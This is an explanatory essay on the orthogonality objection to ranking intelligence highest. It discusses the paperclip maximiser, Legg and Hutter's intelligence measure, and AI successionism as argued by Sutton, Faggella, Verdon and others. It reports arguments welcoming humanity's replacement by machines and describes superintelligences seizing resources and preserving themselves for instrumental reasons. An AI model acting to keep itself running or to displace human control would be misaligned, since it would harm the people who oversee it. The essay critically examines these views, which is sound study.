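# Is intelligence the highest value? The objection that a superintelligence could share nothing humans care about

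## The claim about intelligence and the objection to it

Some technologists and philosophers hold that intelligence matters most about human beings and the world. On this view, a future run by machines far more intelligent than people would be a better future, even if no people were left in it. Others object that intelligence is an ability and does not determine what a mind wants, so a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still care about nothing that people care about. The dispute draws on an old question in moral philosophy about what is good for its own sake, and a newer one in AI research about how a machine's abilities relate to its goals.

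### The claim in its simplest form

The argument for the view starts from the belief, which most people share, that it is worse to kill a human than a frog. Philosophers say that humans have higher moral standing, meaning that their interests deserve more weight for their own sake. Many people would attribute this to the human capacity to think, reason and plan. But if intelligence gives humans higher moral standing than frogs, then a machine that exceeds human intelligence by as much as humans exceed frogs should have higher moral standing than humans.

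In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the route to a higher moral standing than ours that looks most straightforward is to have much more of something that already makes beings matter. Rational capacity is one candidate, and Schwitzgebel applies the same reasoning to pleasure and to the capacity for friendship, work and play. Intelligence has particular appeal, though. In *Smart Is Not Sentient*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes and rejects a long habit among psychologists, especially American ones, of taking "smarter" to mean "more of a person". Some prominent figures in the technology industry draw a practical conclusion from this way of thinking. Google's co-founder Larry Page, for example, argued for letting "the best minds win", according to an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

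The claim that intelligence is the highest value can mean that a more intelligent machine matters more than a person, or that a world with more intelligence in it is a better world. Schwitzgebel replies to the first claim that people do not normally think a brilliant person deserves more moral consideration than an average one, which suggests that moral standing works like a threshold and that everyone past it is equal. An earlier paper, *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), similarly raises the possibility that a machine capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human might be humanity's peer and not its superior. This reply does not refute the second claim, since someone can hold that all persons count equally and still prefer a future with more intelligence in it. The objection about goals applies to both claims, but mainly to the second.

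### The terms of the dispute

"Intelligence" has a thin and a thick sense, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. In the thin sense, it is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. A burglar who plans a break-in perfectly is intelligent in this sense. In the thick sense, it also includes good judgement about which ends are worth pursuing, which is usually called wisdom.

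In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) illustrates the difference with an example from another philosopher, Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but points out that the man could still plan faultlessly and so be highly intelligent in the thin sense. Bostrom prefers the thin sense because it is more useful for working out what a machine would do. "Intelligence" without a qualifier here means the thin sense.

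A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division but is not a superintelligence, because it can only do arithmetic. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, excluded the chess computer Deep Blue for the same reason. Companies and the scientific community achieve things that no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Bostrom's list of fields includes scientific creativity, social skills and "general wisdom". If general wisdom included good judgement about which ends to pursue, a superintelligence would have that judgement by definition, and the objection could not arise. The objection needs only a weaker sense of wisdom, in which the system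 outperforms people at every task they set it, including giving wise advice.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* ("terminal" is another word for "final"). Someone who wants chocolate puts their car keys in their pocket so they can drive to the supermarket and buy some. They want the keys only as a means to the chocolate, so when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, they take the keys out again.

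Yudkowsky also sets the distinction out as a small calculation. A woman has pneumonia, and her brother can give her penicillin or not. He assigns a utility of 1 to the outcome in which she lives and 0 to the outcome in which she dies. He believes that she will live with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of the probability of the outcome given the action times its utility:

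EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Giving the drug scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it scores 0.3, so he gives it. The utilities represent his final goal. His wish to give penicillin is instrumental and depends entirely on the probabilities. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would lose that wish but keep the goal. A murderous relative might have the same medical knowledge and the opposite utilities, 0 if she lives and 1 if she dies. The same formula then gives 0.1 for giving the drug and 0.7 for withholding it, so this relative withholds it. The two relatives agree on every medical fact and reason equally well.

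Goals are facts about agents, while intrinsic value is the worth a thing has in itself, apart from what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for them to get what they need, and that may be good because it pleases them. If we keep asking what is good about each answer, eventually we can only say "it just is", and the thing we say this about has intrinsic value. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for intrinsic value, which is to imagine the thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would be good.

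A final goal need not have intrinsic value. A miser may want banknotes for their own sake, but that doesn't make the banknotes worth any more. Most people assume that what they want most deeply is mostly worth wanting too, but a machine's final goals might not be.

### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example of such a machine is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In an early published version, in Bostrom's 2003 paper, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. *Squiggle maximizer formerly paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, credits Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians email list. An older wording, visible in the revision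 history of the Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer*, traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003. Paperclips were a deliberate choice. They stir no feelings, and nobody is likely to build a machine exactly like this, so the example isolates the point about goals.

The machine would pass any test of ability. It would do excellent physics, because physics helps with making paperclips, and it would be charming for as long as charm helped too. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the similar example of a machine that makes tiny titanium cubes. Such a machine could get top marks in a written ethics exam and predict exactly which jokes a person would laugh at. It would know what people mean by "good" and "funny", but this would influence its actions only where it led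 to more cubes.

Beyond the first few boxes, a paperclip maximizer's output would be of no use to anyone. LessWrong concedes that this looks more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence. The machine is stupid judged by human goals, since it sacrifices life, love and variety for paperclips, but it pursues its own goal superbly. It would even work to become more intelligent, but only because that would help it make more paperclips. This is awkward for anyone who ranks intelligence highest, because a universe could then contain an enormous amount of intelligence and no one who valued it for its own sake.

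Yudkowsky later said that in the paperclip story he intended, the designers ask for something sensible, but the machine develops a different goal that looks arbitrary from outside. Many people have instead taken the story as a warning about careless instructions, in which a factory owner asks for paperclips and gets far too many. The newer name, "squiggle maximiser", avoids that reading because it refers to a tiny molecular shape that nobody would think to request.

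### The objection, step by step

The objection runs as follows.

1. Intelligence does not fix final goals.
2. So a superintelligence could lack every final goal that humans have.
3. What humans value includes much besides intelligence.
4. So a world rich in intelligence alone could lack most of what is worth having.

Premises 1 and 2 are about how minds work. Premise 1, stated precisely, is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry from a reference site on AI alignment, stresses that the thesis is descriptive. Someone can accept it without favouring paperclips or believing that all moralities are equally well founded. We can assess the thesis using the theory of how agents make decisions and by observing whether the values of people and AI models shift as their abilities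 grow.

The word "final" in premise 2 matters because a paperclip maximiser would share many instrumental goals with people. It would want energy, factories and knowledge. It would also want to keep running. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why with the example of a coffee-fetching robot. The robot doesn't need to fear death to step out of the way of a truck. It only needs to understand that it can't deliver the coffee if it is crushed. Someone who saw a paperclip maximiser building laboratories and protecting itself might mistakenly think it shared their final goals too.

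Premise 3 is also factual, though it is about people. We can test it with surveys, experiments and the record of how people live. The philosopher William Frankena compiled one of the longest lists of things that thinkers have considered good in themselves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces it. The list includes beauty, friendship, freedom, and adventure and novelty. The entries closest to intelligence are knowledge, understanding and wisdom.

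Premise 4 is about what is good, and no survey can establish it, because people might value things that are not worth valuing. Someone who ranks intelligence highest can grant that nearly everybody prizes friendship and humour, and answer that nearly everybody overrates them. The objector therefore needs a further assumption, that at least a good part of what humans value is worth valuing. The evidence for that assumption consists of arguments and considered judgements about cases. Moore's case against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, has the same form. Moore pointed out that a hedonist must prefer a world containing nothing but pleasure to a world that also has knowledge, love and beauty but slightly less pleasure, and he found that absurd. Replacing pleasure with intelligence in this argument gives premise 4.

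One can therefore resist the objection at different points. A philosopher who thinks that a sufficiently clever mind would discover what is good and come to want it rejects premise 1. Someone who welcomes machine successors may accept all the objection's claims about how minds work but reject premise 4. Evidence that persuades one of them may not persuade the other.

### Three questions that people run together

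Both conclusions in the argument are about what could happen. A single possible counterexample is enough to refute the claim that more intelligence always makes a better world, but not the milder claim that it usually does. How much the paperclip maximiser proves depends on which question a person is asking: whether such a mind is possible, whether anyone is likely to build one, or whether its world would be bad.

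The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. According to Arbital, it requires only that at least one such agent exists in the space of possible designs. It does not imply that every design could hold every goal. Bostrom notes in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible without being easy to build.

The likelihood of a superintelligence that shares nothing humans care about depends on what developers try to make and what their methods actually produce, and estimates differ. In 2012 Bostrom thought it easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values, but that was before language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement treats likelihood separately from orthogonality and argues that the preferences current training most readily instils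 are complex, weird and unintended. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, calls the paperclip scenario "dreaded but unrealistic", while allowing that a machine could become very powerful without becoming more conscious or more moral. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so a critic who replies that nobody would ever build a paperclip maximiser has not refuted it. An equally common mistake is to conclude that a superintelligence's goal will be random because it could have any goal.

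Whether the resulting world would be bad is a question about value, and we can ask it even if nobody ever builds such a machine. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander tells two stories about a galaxy without humans in charge. In one, machines with recognisable hopes argue about politics, build monuments and make art that humans could not follow. In the other, a paperclip maximiser with no consciousness destroys every trace of human history to use the atoms. Alexander expects something in between by default, and thinks that how good it would be depends on such things as whether the machines are conscious, whether they are distinct individuals, and whether art and curiosity survive among them. The machines in both stories are highly intelligent, so intelligence cannot be what makes one story better than the other.

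The computer scientist Venkat Arun suggests that even relentless paperclip production could produce exploration, cooperation, conflict and perhaps culture as side effects. Rogue machines might evolve inside the larger system, much as some viruses may have begun as escaped pieces of cells. "A barren objective does not necessarily produce a barren world", Arun writes, while agreeing that the outcome would be a catastrophe for humanity. The harm to humanity is a separate objection from the one about what the world would contain afterwards. Alexander would want to fight off an alien fleet that came to exterminate humanity even if the aliens were conscious, more advanced and had hopes of their own, because people have a right not to be killed.

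## The case for ranking intelligence highest

Critics sometimes describe everyone who would welcome machine successors as a worshipper of intelligence. Some of these people do rank intelligence highest, but several of the best known prize something else, such as consciousness or bliss. Those who put intelligence first could mean any of four things:

- Intelligence is the only thing with intrinsic value.
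- Intelligence has more intrinsic value than friendship, pleasure or any other good.
- Intelligence is the source of all other goods.
- Greater intelligence gives a right to rule.

### What each claim needs

Hardly anyone seems to defend the claim that intelligence is the only intrinsic good. In the thin sense, intelligence is skill at reaching ends, and it would be strange for the skill to matter if none of the ends did. The claim also implies that a torturer's clever planning makes the world better and that the victim's pain doesn't matter in itself. Using the thick sense, which includes wisdom, doesn't help. A wise person comforts a grieving friend because the friend's grief matters, so wisdom presupposes that something besides wisdom matters.

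The claim that intelligence is the greatest of several goods is easier to defend. Its holders can agree that friendship and humour are good, and they have the comparison between humans and frogs on their side. Suppose that the value of a world is a weighted sum of the intelligence (I), friendship (F) and pleasure (P) in it, with the largest weight on intelligence:

V = 5I + 3F + 2P

A human world with 10 units of each good scores 100. A machine world with 30 units of intelligence and nothing else scores 150, so someone can sincerely value friendship and still prefer the machine world. But a world with 100 units of pleasure and nothing else scores 200, even though pleasure has the smallest weight. The argument depends less on the weights than on the assumption that enough of one good can make up for losing all the others. An opponent can reject that assumption without disputing any of the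 weights.

The most widely believed of the four is probably that intelligence is the source of other goods. People needed intelligence to make vaccines, symphonies and courts of law, and more intelligent machines might make better ones. But people also needed it to make nerve gas, so if intelligence is valuable because of what it produces, its value depends on what its owner is trying to produce. Other things could also be the source. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest prize, believes it is cooperation. NUS News, the National University of Singapore's news site, quotes him calling cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world".

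People already accept some authority that rests on ability. Parents decide for small children, and passengers let the pilot fly the plane. But passengers trust the pilot partly because the pilot also wants to land safely. A hijacker who flies better than the pilot has no right to the cockpit. So even if greater ability supports a right to rule, the ruler's purposes matter too.

### The forerunners and Larry Page

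Hans Moravec, a roboticist, was an early advocate of machine successors, which he called "mind children". Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as saying that the machines alarmed him less than they did others because he saw them as "ourselves in more potent form". On this view, the machines are worthy heirs because they are our kin as well as more powerful than us.

Sutton makes the same comparison. Frank Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton asked a journalist whether parents would want a button that turned their child off if the child did the wrong thing. Most parents would be horrified. But human children come with a capacity for affection and a sense of fairness that parents do not have to design, and a paperclip maximiser would have neither, even if we called it a child.

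The computer scientist Hugo de Garis took a harder line in his 2005 book *The Artilect War*. He predicted a war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines he called artilects, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, although he thought the machines might exterminate humanity. Of these figures, he comes closest to ranking intelligence above everything else, since the machines' superiority is supposed to justify the risk.

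Larry Page's views are known mainly from other people's accounts. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing, at the 2015 party where Page and Elon Musk quarrelled, that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. "Natural" and "desirable" are separate claims, and Tegmark reports no argument connecting them. Page's remark about letting the best minds win, which is also second-hand, sounds more like a claim about who should rule.

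### Sutton's argument for succession

Sutton has set out his reasoning more fully. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
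4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. He includes the step about government because a united humanity might decide to stop. The step about power is the most open to doubt. It fits humans and chimpanzees well, but the cleverest people do not run most countries. Sutton could answer that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be more like a gap between species.

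Sutton doesn't claim in any of these steps that intelligence is good. He gives his reasons for welcoming the outcome separately. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he counts building a mind as a triumph of science and the humanities. He also asks his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe", whose history he divides into four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things.

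Sutton contrasts design with replication. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who understood it could change it deliberately, and their machines could design others. Patel replied that AI involves handing great power very quickly to "entities we don't fully understand". If that is right, today's systems are not yet designed in Sutton's sense, and the transition he is proud of has not happened.

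Sutton also told Patel that he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. In the interview that Landymore reports, he denied that there is anything sacred about humanity, and said that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their replacement "would be OK". Whether people are holding it back depends on what makes one universe better than another. He called humans the most interesting part of the universe for now, which suggests that he values how interesting a thing is at least as much as how clever it is.

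His views do not fit well with the claim that greater intelligence gives a right to rule. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior status, but he was arguing for their freedom, and he opposes centralised control by anyone. He also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Most people have not agreed to be succeeded, so this condition could rule out much of what he expects to happen.

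### From "will happen" to "should happen"

In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in February 2026, Sutton (2026) describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and adds that, in that case, people should embrace it with courage and pride. The argument assumes that people should embrace whatever is inevitable, which is false. Everyone will die, but it doesn't follow that anyone's death is good. If an event is inevitable, people have a reason not to waste effort on preventing it. They may also have a reason to make peace with it, which is the best reading of Sutton's call for courage. But pride is appropriate only if the result is good.

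Sutton also grants that succession could go well or badly, so at most it is inevitable that some kind of succession happens, and people may still be able to influence which kind. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps and objected on this ground. A Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s had good reason to want change, but would have been wise to ask what kind before backing the Bolsheviks. Patel also argued that kinship doesn't make a successor acceptable, since Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. He suggested giving AI good values the way parents try to teach children honesty. When Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on, Patel thought not, but pointed out that parents manage to teach their children without them.

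Kulveit describes a common way of avoiding this difficulty. A speaker defends the modest claim that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable. Once the audience accepts this, the speaker proceeds as if it supported the much stronger claim that the succession we are likely to get by default is good.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, tries to use thermodynamics to argue from what will happen to what should happen. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel quotes him calling e/acc a "meta-religion" that has faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. She also quotes his statement that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning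 that it does not favour intelligence that runs on brains over intelligence that runs on chips.

In the movement's founding notes, which Kulveit quotes, Verdon argues that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. He cites a result in physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simple form it compares how likely a process is to run forwards and backwards:

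P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy that the process produces, in suitable units. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times more likely to run forwards than backwards, and for everyday objects σ is so large that a broken cup never reassembles itself. But the theorem only compares a process with its own reverse. It does not rank different futures, and it does not mention intelligence. A forest fire also quickly turns free energy into entropy. Even if physics did favour intelligence, that would not make intelligence good. Verdon wants to "help" the process accelerate. That makes sense only if human choices affect the process, and if they do, people can ask whether to help at all.

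Three other writers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, have a better argument for going fast. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, they hold that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Someone who accepts this might build AI first to have some influence over how it turns out. But influence is useful only to people who already have a view about which outcomes are good, and the argument gives them no basis for choosing that view.

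### Consciousness, growth and bliss

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that people would want it to take over from them. Kulveit quotes him hoping for a mind that is "above man as man is above rodents", but power is not his only criterion. According to Samuel, he thinks that the "flame of consciousness", the capacity for experience and moral value, may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is only the torch that carries it at present. He wants the flame to spread and grow. He also wants the powers by which living things persist, which he calls "potentia", a word borrowed from the philosopher Spinoza, to keep expanding into forms that nobody can now foresee.

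Landymore finds it inconsistent to treat humanity as expendable while giving conscious beings a vital role in the cosmos. Under Faggella's metaphor the two views are consistent, because humanity is a torch that can be replaced as long as the flame of consciousness keeps burning. But if the machines that replaced humanity were not conscious, the flame would go out, and no amount of intelligence would make up for the loss. Faggella therefore has as much reason as his critics to fear a paperclip maximiser that feels nothing.

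Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. The reasoning that worries him starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. Eight billion people averaging 10 units of wellbeing would have a total of 80 billion. A trillion machines with only 1 unit each would have 1,000 billion, more than twelve times as much, and machines are much easier to copy than people.

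Intelligence counts in this sum only as a means to wellbeing. A utilitarian of this kind would prefer a galaxy of simple, happy programs to a galaxy of brilliant ones that feel nothing, while someone who ranks intelligence highest would have to choose the brilliant ones. Both would accept humanity's replacement, but they would disagree about what should replace it.

### Giving up control and giving up experience

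Critics use "successionism" for the view that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity. Some distinguish two kinds. Control successionism is the view that humans should not steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that humans need not be the ones who experience it, so a universe containing only AIs could be as good as one with people in it, or better.

A person can accept control succession without experiential succession, or the reverse. In Iain Banks's Culture series of science fiction novels, vastly intelligent machines run a civilisation in which people live long, pleasant lives. Someone who wants that future accepts control succession but not experiential succession. Conversely, someone might want humans to stay in charge just long enough to plan a future that contains only digital minds.

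Control successionism also comes in degrees. A mild form, which many people would consider, is handing a ministry to software that nobody can bribe. A much stronger form holds that humans should not have the final say even over their own lives. High intelligence is an incomplete argument for control succession, because whoever is in control also needs the right goals. It is hardly an argument for experiential succession, because if what matters is that someone enjoys the future, the important question is whether the machines can enjoy anything.

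Samuel met people with a range of views at an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor, which Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organisers let her attend on condition that, of the people she quoted, she name only the keynote speakers. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

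The guests also disagreed with each other. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that people should merge with AI and then let it direct the evolution of both, though not every human would survive. A researcher at a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a paperclip maximiser could also have learned from every human book.

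Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Landymore quotes, thinks its believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". Both are impressions from people who move in these circles, and a gathering of guests selected for their interest in the subject can't show how common the view is among AI researchers.

### Musk's "bootloader" post and the word "successionism"

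On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing left to do. Musk had used the image to express worry in an August 2014 post, quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, which begins "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) says the new post recasts that warning, and adds that Musk continues to express concern about AI safety.

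Many readers thought Musk had endorsed the end of humanity. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) collects several reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that the world's richest man "is ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk was claiming that we are building a successor species.

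The post supports these readings only in part. It treats the spread of machine intelligence as success for humanity, but machines could spread to the stars while people went on living on Earth. Musk's later remarks point the same way. On 20 October he predicted to the biographer Walter Isaacson that keeping humans in control of everything would not be feasible once machines were far beyond them, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In a 1 December interview with *Tablet* magazine, which Huxiu also published in Chinese translation, he was asked whether the bootloader role was a tragedy or a law of nature. Musk answered that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence millions of times over, but that humans should not therefore leave the stage. He wanted them to remain as a safeguard, and named Banks's Culture as the future he likes best.

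So Musk seems to expect control succession and reject experiential succession. But both interviews came after the outcry, which makes them better evidence of the position he now defends than of what he meant when he wrote the post.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the word "successionism" draws attention to one faction and hides a broader agreement. AI successionists want autonomous machines to displace humanity "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many others in the technology industry reject that, but hope that humans will turn themselves into posthumans by merging with machines or uploading their minds, which means running a digital copy of a brain as software. Torres gives the example of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Torres argues that the biological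 species would disappear under either plan.

Torres acknowledges that someone could want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary people, but considers this implausible because ordinary people would be useless to posthumans and use up resources that posthumans wanted. That assumes posthumans would keep only what is useful to them. Whether they would depends on their final goals, and people already spend money protecting species that are of no use to anyone. Torres is right, though, that someone can oppose AI successionism and still welcome a future without biological humans. The objection about alien goals is also weaker against uploading, because an uploaded person would at least start out with human goals.

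### Why the view spreads

Kulveit asks why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. He argues that it relieves uncomfortable tensions created by working on AI. Most people who build AI have heard the argument that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect, and extinction is a dreadful one. People want to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned from the last few centuries that technology generally makes life better. All of these pressures are stronger for people closer to the research.

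To relieve the tension, a belief has to tell AI developers that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good, and successionism does. Kulveit thinks nobody needed to invent it for this purpose, because people recombine old ideas, and while most combinations die out, the ones that make their holders feel better survive. Its ingredients include disgust at human cruelty, the image of machines as children, the belief that progress is unstoppable, and the habit of extending moral concern to new groups. Kulveit adds that AI models can now pass on such ideas, usually in softer forms such as talk of partnership between humans and machines.

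This may well be how many people came to the view, but it does not show that they are wrong. Fear may explain why a patient believes her scan was clear, but we would have to look at the scan to find out whether it was. An explanation like Kulveit's can still weaken one kind of evidence. If successionism would attract AI researchers whether or not it was true, the fact that some of them believe it gives other people little reason to agree. Sutton's four-step argument does not depend on how many people believe it, so his critics still have to examine each step.

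The same method also works in the other direction, since people have an obvious motive for believing that humans matter more than anything else. One commenter on Kulveit's essay complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that he has overlapping concerns about how beliefs in AI doom spread.

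He does think successionism is false and dangerous, and gives separate reasons in an appendix. One is that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before deciding whether to hand anything over. Another is that nobody yet understands consciousness or value well enough to know what the loss of humanity would destroy. That would be a reason to wait even if succession turned out to be a good idea.

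## Why intelligence leaves final goals open

According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence does not guarantee good goals. If it did, people could hand the future to the most intelligent machine available without worrying about its goals. Defenders of the thesis begin by defining intelligence precisely enough to measure it, without regard to whether an agent's goals are worth having.

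### A measure that leaves goals out

The best-known definition of this kind comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed many existing definitions into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
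- μ is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The most it can be is 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
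- Σ adds up the weighted results over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 bits and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other would score 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125. The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can calculate the complexity K exactly, so people can only estimate the score.

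Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification for the weights. Other weights would rank agents differently, but the intelligence measure would still depend only on how much reward they collect.

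Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If the player instead wins a dollar for a wrong guess, the best strategy is always to guess zero (or always two), which wins three-quarters of the time. An intelligent player learns to do well under either rule.

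The formula treats more serious matters the same way. One environment might reward an agent for curing patients and another for infecting them. Success in either raises the agent's score, and an agent that refused to infect anyone would score lower. The formula therefore captures the thin sense of intelligence, because the environment sets the reward and the score depends only on how well the agent obtains it.

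But a definition can't prove the orthogonality thesis. Legg and Hutter's agents may do many different things, but in a narrow sense they all have the same final goal, which is to get reward. This leaves open whether agents with other final goals could be just as capable.

### If intelligence is not a single scale

Both the formula and the phrase "any level of intelligence" seem to assume that we can rank all minds from less to more intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we can't. They also define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But the number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and they see only arbitrary ways to weigh them against each other. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another about as plausible will give it a very different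 score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others that people find easy. Language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests, but they think this shows little about the models' other abilities. At best, IQ scores correlate with one type of broader ability, and only in humans.

Suppose machine A scores 9 for physics and 4 for persuasion, while machine B scores 5 and 8. A's total is higher (22 to 18) if physics counts double, but B's is higher (21 to 17) if persuasion does, so neither is simply more intelligent. The mathematician Häggström (2021) suggests in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an agent becomes more intelligent if it improves in at least one dimension and gets worse in none. This definition can rank some machines whatever the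 weights. For example, a machine that scored 10 for physics and 9 for persuasion would be more intelligent than both A and B.

The orthogonality thesis does not require intelligence to be a single scale. With a small change of wording, it says that more or less any profile of abilities can go with more or less any final goal. The idea of superintelligence does not require a single scale either, because a system could outperform the best human minds in practically every field without one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely than such all-round superiority, but that is a prediction about what people will build.

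If their view is right, anyone who claims that a world of machines would contain more intelligence than a world of people has to decide how much weight to give skill at physics relative to skill at persuasion or at reading emotions. That decision is partly a judgement about which abilities are worth having, so intelligence can't be the only thing they value. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that intelligence may matter morally only because it usually accompanies something else, such as the capacity to feel. In a strange intelligence, the two might not go together.

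### One planner and three scoring rules

Like the two relatives deciding whether to give penicillin, a planner can use the same knowledge for different goals. Suppose it has three plans and predicts how many paperclips and how much human welfare each would produce. The last column multiplies the two numbers, which favours plans that produce some of both.

| Plan | Paperclips | Welfare | Paperclips × welfare |
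|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| C | 10 | 60 | 600 |

The planner chooses A if it scores plans by paperclips, C if it scores them by welfare, and B if it scores them by the product of the two. It makes the same predictions with the same skill in all three cases.

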